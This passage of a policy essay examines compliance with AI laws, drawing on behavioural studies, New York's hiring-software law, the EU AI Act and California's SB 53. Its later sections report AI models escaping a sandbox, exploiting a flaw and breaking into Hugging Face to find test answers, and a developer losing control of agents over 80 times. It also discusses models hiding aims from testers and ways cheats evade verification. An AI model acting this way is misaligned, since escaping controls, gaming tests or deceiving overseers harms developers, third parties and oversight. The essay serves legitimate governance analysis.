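A better-known experiment, reported in Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (1998), points the same way. They counted how many parents arrived late to collect their children from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, some of the centres introduced a small fine for lateness and kept it for twelve weeks. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *A Fine Is A Price*, six centres had the fine and four served as a comparison. Late arrivals eventually rose to about twice the earlier rate at the centres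 with the fine, and stayed high after it was abolished. Parents who had once felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting apparently came to see the extra time as something they could buy, much as Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man" sees no difference between a fine and a tax.

This study, sometimes cited as evidence that rules need strong penalties, is at least as good evidence that a rule can work without one. The closing time was already a rule before the fine, and most parents kept to it. The small fine made lateness more common. The risk for AI law is that developers will treat penalties as fees. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that SB 53's framework duty covers, so a developer might come to see it as the price of skipping a test. A fine for a false report is harder to see that way, because most people do not think of permission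 to lie as something a government sells.

### What people think of someone just over the line

Laws often reflect moral opinions that people already hold, so people's disapproval of illegal acts does not show that the law influenced them. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, addressed this problem by studying laws with numerical thresholds. In Britain, for example, it is illegal to sell alcohol to a customer aged 17 years and 11 months but legal to sell it to one aged 18 years and one month, though the two sales are otherwise almost the same. If people judge them very differently, the law is the likely reason.

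Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), a working paper, gives the British results in detail. The researchers described short scenes to 1,248 people, who rated how acceptable the behaviour was. Most of them could win £30 by guessing the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report what society thinks rather than their own opinion. On a scale from −1 to +1, ratings for selling alcohol fell by between 0.86 and 1.10 when the customer's age dropped below the legal limit. Ratings fell by similar amounts at the age of consent and at the limit above which travellers must declare cash. A month or two of age made almost no difference when both ages were on the same side of the limit.

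To check whether any stated limit would have had this effect, the researchers told other people about invented limits, such as a petition that called 75 mph the right maximum speed on motorways, where the legal limit is 70. Most of the invented limits had little or no effect. The main exception was drink-driving, where a limit attributed to a panel of scientists moved opinion about as much as the legal one in one version of the test. The full study covered about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, found the same general pattern among some 4,000 residents of Florida and Texas.

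SB 53 also sets a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model. If the public reacted to it as it does to the drinking age, people would think much worse of a developer for skipping tests on a model just over the threshold than on one just under it. But few people have heard of this threshold, and these experiments measured opinions, not behaviour.

Ratings fell less at the limits for speeding and drink-driving. The researchers' follow-up questions suggest this was because people thought that police found these offences harder to measure accurately and that drivers often committed them by accident. The effect was generally weaker among people who held those views. Lane and colleagues explain the law's influence partly by what strangers learn about a person from a conviction, but case C involves no conviction. The law could still affect what the developer's own staff think of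 the lie, since only they know about it.

### Rule-breaking that other people can see

Disobedience can spread from one rule to another. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The spreading of disorder*, tested this in six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen. In one of them, described by The Wilson Quarterly (2009), signs at a car park told people not to lock bicycles to a fence and to walk about 200 metres to another entrance. When the experimenters left four bicycles near the fence but not locked to it, 73 percent of people took the longer route, compared with 18 percent when the bicycles were locked to the fence.

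Volker (2017) repeated and extended the experiments in 33 neighbourhoods, with 84 field experiments and 12,528 people. The results supported the original idea, but signs of disorder had a smaller influence than the original study suggested.

Even a small effect of this kind would be a reason to worry about case B. If developers openly stopped testing and nobody reacted, they might also take less care over other duties, such as reporting serious incidents. A secret breach cannot spread by example. But players in the St. Gallen experiment acted on what they expected of others, whom they could not observe, so a rumour that rivals were lying might do some of the same damage.

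### Tyler's survey in Chicago

The psychologist Tom Tyler asked why people obey ordinary laws when they are unlikely to be caught. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke six laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and what they thought of the police and courts. People who thought the authorities deserved obedience reported breaking the law less often, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. People's own moral views mattered even more. Their opinion of the authorities depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted.

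Tyler measured whether people *believe* that an authority is legitimate, whereas Joseph Raz asked whether it really has a claim to be obeyed. Tyler also relied on what people admitted over the telephone, and law-abiding people may be more inclined to speak well of the courts. In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the later research and accepted that perceptions of fair treatment are correlated with obedience, but concluded that nobody had convincingly shown that those perceptions cause it. Regulators who cannot enforce a rule still have good reason to treat developers fairly if they want them to follow it, but this research does not show how much that will improve compliance.

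### Companies

Penalties matter more in studies of companies. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward examined water pollution by American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). One additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year, and other mills responded almost as strongly as the one fined. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Mills report their own discharges, so some of the reduction may reflect changes in reporting rather than less pollution. The study suggests that the regulator in case A could influence the whole industry with a single well-publicised fine.

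Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 comes closer to a duty with no sanction at all. It requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep forced labour out of their business and supply chains, even if they have done nothing. The government can ask a court to order a company to comply, but it had never done so when an independent review of the Act reported in 2019. The review estimated that 40 percent of the companies covered were not complying at all, and found that some of the others treated the statement as a formality. So perhaps 60 percent complied, at least on paper, with almost no risk of a penalty. But publishing a statement costs little and anyone can see whether a company has done it, whereas an AI developer that reports an alarming test result may have to delay a product worth a great deal of money.

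Differences in stakes and competition are two large obstacles to applying the laboratory results to AI developers. The students in St. Gallen gave up about $4.50 by contributing everything. If one player in that game contributed everything and the other two contributed nothing, the first ended with 10 points and the others with 30 each, less any fine, and the game was over. A developer in that position would have to keep competing against richer rivals, and its investors might replace managers who wanted to obey the rule.

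Expectations probably matter for AI companies too. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they follow each other's releases closely. Each might be more willing to test thoroughly if it believed the others were doing so, and public commitments could support that belief, much as the votes did in St. Gallen. This is more plausible for testing than for honest reporting, since rivals may hear about a delayed launch or a large testing team.

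*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required the factories to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to reduce their pollution even though the limit had not changed.

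## Compliance with AI laws now in force

Under Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software, employers hire the auditors who check their software, much as the factories in Gujarat hired theirs. The auditors compare how the software treats people of different races and sexes. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so nobody has been able to measure how many obey it.

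### Missing audits in New York

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students, acting as job seekers, searched for the required documents of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect in July 2023. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Surveys suggested that hiring software was common, so a reader might conclude that about 95 percent of these employers were breaking the law.

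The researchers refused to draw that conclusion. The law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, software does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn by people or from other evidence. An employer that treats a score as one of several equal criteria does not need an audit. Two companies can therefore rent the same program and have different duties, depending on how their recruiters use it. Outsiders cannot see how recruiters use a score, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's view of whether the law applies to it.

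So a missing audit has many possible explanations. The employer may not use such software, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover its software. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have published the report on a page the students did not find, or commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. The researchers call this situation *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders cannot call missing proof of compliance a breach because they cannot tell whether the rule applies.

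The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used software that the law covers. If all of them did, about 5 percent published the required audit. If only the 18 that published audits did, the rate was 100 percent. The students' search is consistent with both rates and anything in between. H. L. A. Hart measured a rule's efficacy by asking whether people obey it more often than not, and nobody can say whether Local Law 144 meets that test.

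Employers have a reason to stay silent because a published audit might supply evidence for a discrimination case. Such a case can cost far more than the city's fines, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. American enforcement agencies use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates suggests discrimination. If 50 percent of male applicants advance and 40 percent of female applicants do, the ratio is exactly 0.8. Local Law 144 requires employers to report such ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 can comply fully by publishing it, though publishing it could expose the employer to a lawsuit under other laws.

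The published audits look reassuring. According to *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, the earlier researchers collected 13 different reports, so some of the 18 employers had apparently posted the same one. Of the 386 ratios in those reports, 96 percent were above 0.8. The software may be mostly fair, or employers with worse figures may have kept them private, and the published reports cannot show which.

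Gerchick and colleagues made a much longer search, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, but such software does not always score or reject anyone, so that figure is not a fair baseline for the 2 percent. Some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy.

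Even a published audit may prove little, because many applicants do not state their race or sex and audits often leave those applicants out. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance. The ratio of the two rates is 0.84, above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. If another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women who did not advance, the true rate for women would be 42 in 140, or 30 percent, and the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported no ratios below the threshold, but that the tools could often fall below it if the missing applicants were counted.

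### An agency that waits for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This suits the law badly because a candidate who receives no notice does not know that software scored the application, and so does not know there is anything to complain about. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints when it was published.

The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 line, and that 75 percent of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that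 one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer in question.

The best-known figures in the Comptroller's December 2025 report come from a review of 32 companies. The department had looked at the companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results.

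This is good evidence that the department reviewed audits carelessly. DLA Piper notes that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The count of 17 is poor evidence of how many employers break the law, because these are potential violations that the department has not fully investigated. Several may also belong to one company, so 17 of the 32 companies were not necessarily in breach. Timko and Schmidt explain that the department took the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which listed companies that had already published audits. These were the employers that had done most to comply. Neither review covered the many employers that had published nothing.

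In reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It may well have seen none, but that is weak evidence that employers complied. An agency that rarely looks for violations, and whose phone line loses three calls in four, would see little evidence however many employers broke the law.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better records and closer reviews of audits. It refused to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found.

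Local Law 144 falls mostly under case A because the department is short of staff. Part of its inaction looks more like case B, where officials choose not to act, because searching a few hundred careers pages does not take a large budget, and a group of students has done it. But the department has never announced that it will not enforce the law, so an employer that relied on its inactivity would have no official promise to show a court.

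*Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to start investigations or compel employers to produce evidence, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement. Both may be nearly right. An official can read a company's website and question a bad audit, but without access to internal records may be unable to establish whether an employer that posted no audit was required to have one.

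Null compliance differs from case C, the undetectable false report, because the missing facts in New York are fairly ordinary, and an inspector who could interview recruiters could establish them in an afternoon. The city could also require every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses hiring software and, if so, why it thinks the law does not apply. Failing to file the statement would then be a clear breach. Some employers would no doubt give false reasons, but they would have to lie in writing, which is riskier than saying nothing.

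Gerchick and colleagues report that some news coverage has described Local Law 144 as a law that everyone ignores. That description resembles the "open, notorious and pervasive" violation that West Virginia's courts require before a statute can lapse through disuse, though New York has no such doctrine. Anyone can see that a pawnshop buys gold, so an investigator in Fayette County, West Virginia, could show that no gold buyer there filed the required reports. Nobody could prove the same about New York's employers, even if it were true, because outsiders cannot see which of them use the hiring tools the law covers.

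### The EU's first year and a half

Outsiders can more easily measure compliance with another duty, in the EU's AI Act, to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Researchers can make an image with a company's product and look for the mark. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig did this for 50 widely used image generators in *Missing the Mark* (2025) and found that only a minority marked their images adequately. Their study came out more than a year before the duty began to apply in August 2026, so it measured what companies did voluntarily, and those that fell short were not in breach. It is now mainly useful as a baseline, because repeating the test would show whether the duty has changed anything.

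There is much less evidence on the Act's duties for general-purpose models. None of the four cases exactly fits the year in which these duties applied without enforcement. The legislature had withheld the power to enforce them until a fixed date, so the cause was not a regulator that lacked staff or was unwilling to act. A provider that skipped the required adversarial testing in, say, November 2025 broke a valid rule, but no official could yet compel it to disclose this. The lack of penalties from the Commission that year therefore does not show how many providers complied.

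Since August 2026 the rules have fallen under case A, because the AI Office has the power to enforce them but few staff. Its first requests for information are meant to collect evidence, so a request does not suggest that the Office suspects a breach, and a provider that receives none cannot assume that the Office is satisfied with it. The Office has only begun to ask questions, so it cannot yet estimate compliance.

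The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that assesses job applicants, are among the postponed rules. A survey that found most companies unprepared for them today would measure planning, not compliance. The delay affects comparisons with New York, which already regulates some of the same hiring software. For now, an employer with offices in both places may need an audit in New York but have no obligations under the EU's high-risk rules.

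### California's law and the first accusation

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, leaves less room for null compliance than the New York law does, because its thresholds exclude all but a few companies. The uncertainty is about what each company must do, since each large developer writes the safety framework it then has to follow.

Much of the evidence about compliance also stays with the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they notify the office of another reasonable schedule. Every frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The text in AGORA exempts these incident reports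 and summaries from the state's public records law. The office's first anonymised report on incidents is due from January 2027. Until then, the lack of published incident reports does not show how many reports developers have filed, if any.

The frameworks are public, and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, used one to make the first accusation under the law. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. The Midas Project pointed out that the framework requires special safeguards at that level, to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them,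 as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said the safety report released with the model had clarified the intention. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

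This dispute is more about meaning than secret facts, since the safeguards listed in the framework and the model's release date were public. But OpenAI's defence depends partly on whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy, which nobody can establish with confidence. The company told Nolan that it has no definitive way to assess this ability and relies on substitute tests, which its own experts interpret. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, especially since an earlier, weaker model had already led the field at completing long tasks alone.

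California's legislators avoided the problem of case D by letting developers set their own thresholds, but a smaller version of it has returned because OpenAI chose a threshold that it cannot yet measure reliably. SB 53 does not settle how to treat an uncertain result. Counting it as below the threshold means the safeguards will come late, while counting it as above means every capable model needs them, which may be sensible but is not obviously what OpenAI promised. In a civil action, the Attorney General would have to prove the violation.

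Under the statute, calling the rule "ambiguous" is a better defense against a charge of making false statements about compliance than against a charge of failing to comply. The statute makes an exception for reasonable, good-faith statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, but failure to comply is a separate violation with no such exception. A developer must also publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so OpenAI would have to maintain that the safety report explained the old rule and did not introduce a new one.

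If the Attorney General sued and won, the penalty would depend on how severe the violation was, up to $1 million. Nolan reports that fines could run into millions if a breach continued. The Act does not specify how to count violations when a company leaves a model on the market for months without a safeguard. New York's law also does not specify whether an employer commits one violation per program, per job or per applicant.

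OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with a law nobody had yet enforced, rather than arguing that it could safely disregard the law. A company that defends itself this way accepts that the rule binds it. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about states that justify their breaches by pleading an exception. New York's silent employers may be doing something similar, if they have deliberately arranged their hiring to stay outside the law.

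Compliance with SB 53 may not amount to much, however. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires companies to adopt a plan of their choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if certain dangers came close. A developer that publishes such a change on time, with reasons, obeys SB 53, so every developer could comply with the law while safeguards got worse.

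### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident of SB 53's first year fell largely outside the law's reporting duty. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages from public sources.

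The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move between machines in OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently because they had worked out that it might hold the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI has said it learned of its models' role only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. In a letter of 4 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), a group of state attorneys general accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its isolated environment was in fact isolated.

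SB 53 requires a report only for a critical safety incident, which it defines narrowly. The table compares the four kinds of critical safety incident with the break-in.

| Kind of critical safety incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or alters or removes them, and death or injury results | No known injury |
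| Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come about, where the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Nothing known on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury | Control was lost, but with no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

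The law's exclusion for safety tests is narrower than KQED reported. KQED said the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion appears only in the fourth kind of incident and covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. A lawyer for the state could argue that models that secretly break out of a sandbox are deceiving their developer to escape its controls. OpenAI's lawyer could answer that exploiting a software flaw is not deception, or that the episode did not show a higher risk of mass casualties. A court would have to decide between these arguments only if someone brought a case.

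For the other three kinds, there was nothing to report because nobody is known to have died or been injured. Cases A to D do not apply, because they all assume a duty that someone has failed to enforce. KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to mention it, and noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures. A company that stayed silent about a harmless escape would normally have broken no rule. Its silence would be evidence of a gap in the law, but would not show whether the law works.

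OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before its enactment but soon asked for a stronger law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to protect the whole process better against attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, on a possible motive. He said new requirements cost small rivals relatively more, so they could protect established companies from competition. Kimura thought the safeguards might still be necessary.

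A duty to monitor would help only partly. OpenAI already had reasons to watch these models and, by its own account, did not notice what they were doing. Under SB 53, the 15 days to report an incident such as an escape start only when the developer discovers it, so a company that watches its models less closely will have fewer incidents to report.

### Two lawsuits under an older law

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalty, so private groups that want to act against developers need another law. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order against the companies, not money. It lists several incidents besides the break-in at Hugging Face, including unauthorised access to an Australian government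 health database and a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. The nonprofits argue that the companies know they have no reliable method of controlling their systems and must stop. California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, so the nonprofits may face an obstacle similar to the one that stopped most people from challenging the TikTok extensions.

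The state does not have that difficulty. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

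The caption of the state's complaint cites the unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, not SB 53. Both are much older and broader than SB 53. The unfair competition law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, so the state need not show that an escape fits one of SB 53's four kinds of incident. The older laws also allow a court to order a company to stop, whereas SB 53 provides only for a capped penalty. An order to change how it tests models could matter much more to a company of OpenAI's size than such a fine.

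SB 53 may still bear on the dispute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If any of those policies formed part of its published framework, the same conduct would violate SB 53. The complaint also alleges misleading assurances about safety, and SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk. So conduct that escapes the statute's reporting duty might break two of its other duties. Whether or not the state pursues those violations, the suit shows the risk of treating a gap in an AI law as permission. Developers remain subject to the general law of the place where they work, and prosecutors can use that law when the specialised statute is too narrow.

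The suit has also brought out facts that the reporting duty did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The public had known of only a few of these incidents, apparently because nobody with legal power had asked about the others. When a rule is not enforced, such facts tend to stay unknown, so the lack of known breaches that New York's department cited partly reflects its own inactivity.

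According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to. If the state's account is right, a willing California prosecutor with the power to demand records still cannot list the 80 incidents or establish whether any of them broke SB 53.

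## Which AI duties can be checked, and how likely a breach is to be caught

California learned of OpenAI's 80 escapes only because its Attorney General could demand an answer. What an outsider needs to prove a breach varies greatly between AI duties. The table lists five common duties, starting with the easiest to check.

| Duty | What would prove a breach | Who holds the proof today |
|---|---|---|
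| Publish a document | The document is missing | Everyone |
| Stay under a computing threshold | Chip counts, power use, training logs | The developer and whoever runs the data centre |
| Report training data accurately | The data and records of how the developer used it | The developer and its data suppliers |
| Report test results truthfully | The original results, and evidence of what the developer knew | The developer and a few of its staff |
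| Ensure that a model lacks a dangerous ability or tendency | One demonstration that the model has it | Nobody, until a tester succeeds |

Anyone can show that a company failed to publish a required document if they know the requirement applied to that company. Under New York City's law on hiring software, outsiders can't tell which companies had to publish an audit, so a missing audit is only "null compliance", meaning it doesn't prove a breach.

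A computing threshold is harder to check, but large amounts of computing leave physical traces. If one AI chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second (a round figure for illustration), 10,000 chips would take about 116 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends tracking chips for this reason. Electricity is a poorer guide because it has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to track easily. But finding a data centre is much easier than finding out what it computes, and inspectors who rely on samples and estimates may miss small violations. A developer at ten times the threshold would therefore be far easier to catch than one just over it.

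Outsiders can sometimes get a model to repeat parts of its training data, so a newspaper might prove that a developer used its articles and left them out of its published summary. Failing to find the articles this way proves very little. The developer itself may not know whether it used them, because it often gets data from suppliers it has no particular reason to trust, so its summary can be false without anyone having lied. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes checking information about training data without direct access to the data as an open problem.

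### Checking a test report

A false test report is harder to prove because the developer holds the original results. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated one way of cheating, in which a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They trained neural networks to audit 1,500 simple models, varying how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Seeing the inner workings was decisive for catching substituted answers. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing the inner workings when measuring whether a model treats two groups of people differently.

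These results suggest that the access a regulator needs depends on what it suspects, and that a developer unwilling to open up its model could sometimes offer more queries instead. But the audited models were tiny compared with frontier models, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for those.

In practice, developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The only external investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face is an example. As Goyal and colleagues describe it, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

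A legislature can make lying riskier by adding simpler duties around the difficult one. Under the EU's AI Act, refusing the Commission access to a model can itself lead to a fine, whatever the model would have shown. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors rely on a similar idea, since a country that refuses to cooperate invites the presumption that it is cheating. Regulators can also make it easier for insiders to talk. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and two channels for complaints, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai. The report quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

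### Proving that a model lacks something

Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by eliciting it once, but weeks of failure by skilled testers are only partial evidence that the model lacks it. Hidden tendencies are even harder to rule out. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a model that hides an aim during testing produces the same record as a model without that aim, so no number of ordinary tests can tell them apart.

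Seth and Sankarapu also compared the access that various AI laws seem to assume with the access that independent evaluators actually get. They judged that the EU's duties on the most advanced models are partly checkable, but that checking California's claims about catastrophic risk would require access that no independent checker routinely has. These ratings depend on their own reading of each law, but it is plausible that California's claims are harder to check, because SB 53 gives the state no right to examine a model.

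Looking inside the model may eventually help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which simple detectors, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. But if only 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, such a detector would flag about 999 honest answers along with at least 95 deceptive ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine. Independent evaluators working under current laws also lack the access needed to run such detectors.

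### Six layers and the weakest check

Much of the work on verification concerns agreements between rival countries, which cannot send each other subpoenas. Baker and colleagues considered rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. One of their examples is very close to the testing rule: a requirement to test new frontier models for their usefulness in making weapons of mass destruction before wide release. They propose six layers of verification:

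- security features inside AI chips, which would record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, to check whether the declared work adds up
- programmes that encourage and protect whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The verification layers that depend on people need little new technology, but they fail if everyone who knows about a breach keeps it secret. The hardware layers could reveal much more, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round them until engineers solve a long list of problems.

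Inspectors would need to establish that the developer did the computing it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that its known data centres did no other large jobs, and that it has no hidden data centres. A developer that wants to cheat has to defeat only one of these checks and would sensibly choose the one most likely to fail, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest check.

Suppose that inspectors would catch a false description of a training run with probability 0.9, a secret job in a known data centre with probability 0.8, and a hidden data centre with probability 0.2. A cheat who knows this builds a hidden data centre, so the overall chance of detection is about 0.2, the lowest of the three. Raising the 0.9 to 0.99 would not change this, but raising the 0.2 to 0.5 would raise the overall chance to about 0.5. This is only approximate, because a hidden data centre might cost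 more than the cheat stands to gain, and several small breaches might add up to a large one that no single check would catch.

Adding layers makes detection more likely because one layer can catch a breach that another misses. If three layers each had a 50% chance of finding a hidden data centre, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would find it would be 87.5%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a company whose employees will not talk to a whistleblower hotline has probably also prepared them for interviews.

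For the testing rule, the most useful of these tools may be a chip feature called Confidential Computing. The developer supplies its model and the regulator supplies its test, both encrypted. The chip runs a program that both sides have approved and attaches a digital signature to the result. Neither side sees what the other supplied, and the developer cannot change the score undetected. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. They think skilled attackers could probably break current versions of the feature.

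A signed result would still not show what other tests the developer had run. Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so a developer could run its own tests on a few machines, find something alarming and say nothing. The six layers target large-scale computing and would mostly fail to detect this unless an employee reported it.

### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

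*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to help show that a data centre is not doing work its owner has not declared. The device sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It computes a *hash* of everything that passes, a short code that would change if the data were changed in any way. The regulator receives only the hashes, which reveal nothing about the content, and the company keeps the data.

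Later the regulator can pick some hashes at random and demand the matching data. The company sends the data to a secure facility, which confirms that they match the hashes and reruns the computation. If a company has misreported one record in a thousand, a single check has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the fraud, but 3,200 checks have only about a 4 percent chance of all missing it, however much traffic there is. Neither side has to trust the other's equipment, because optical splitters let each side watch what the other's processors send.

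The design leaves several things unproved:

- Whether the company hid secret data inside a model's ordinary answers. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculated, a very large data centre could leak about 40 megabits a second in this way, enough to smuggle out a large model in under three days.
- Whether data left by some other route, such as a radio signal.
- Whether the company has another data centre that nobody knows about.
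- Whether the work it declared was lawful.

Nobody has built the device yet, although its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. If it worked, it could help to prove years later that a test report was false. If a developer's original results had passed through the device and the developer later substituted more favourable ones, the new results would not match the hashes. This would help only if the original results had left the data centre and the law required the developer to keep them.

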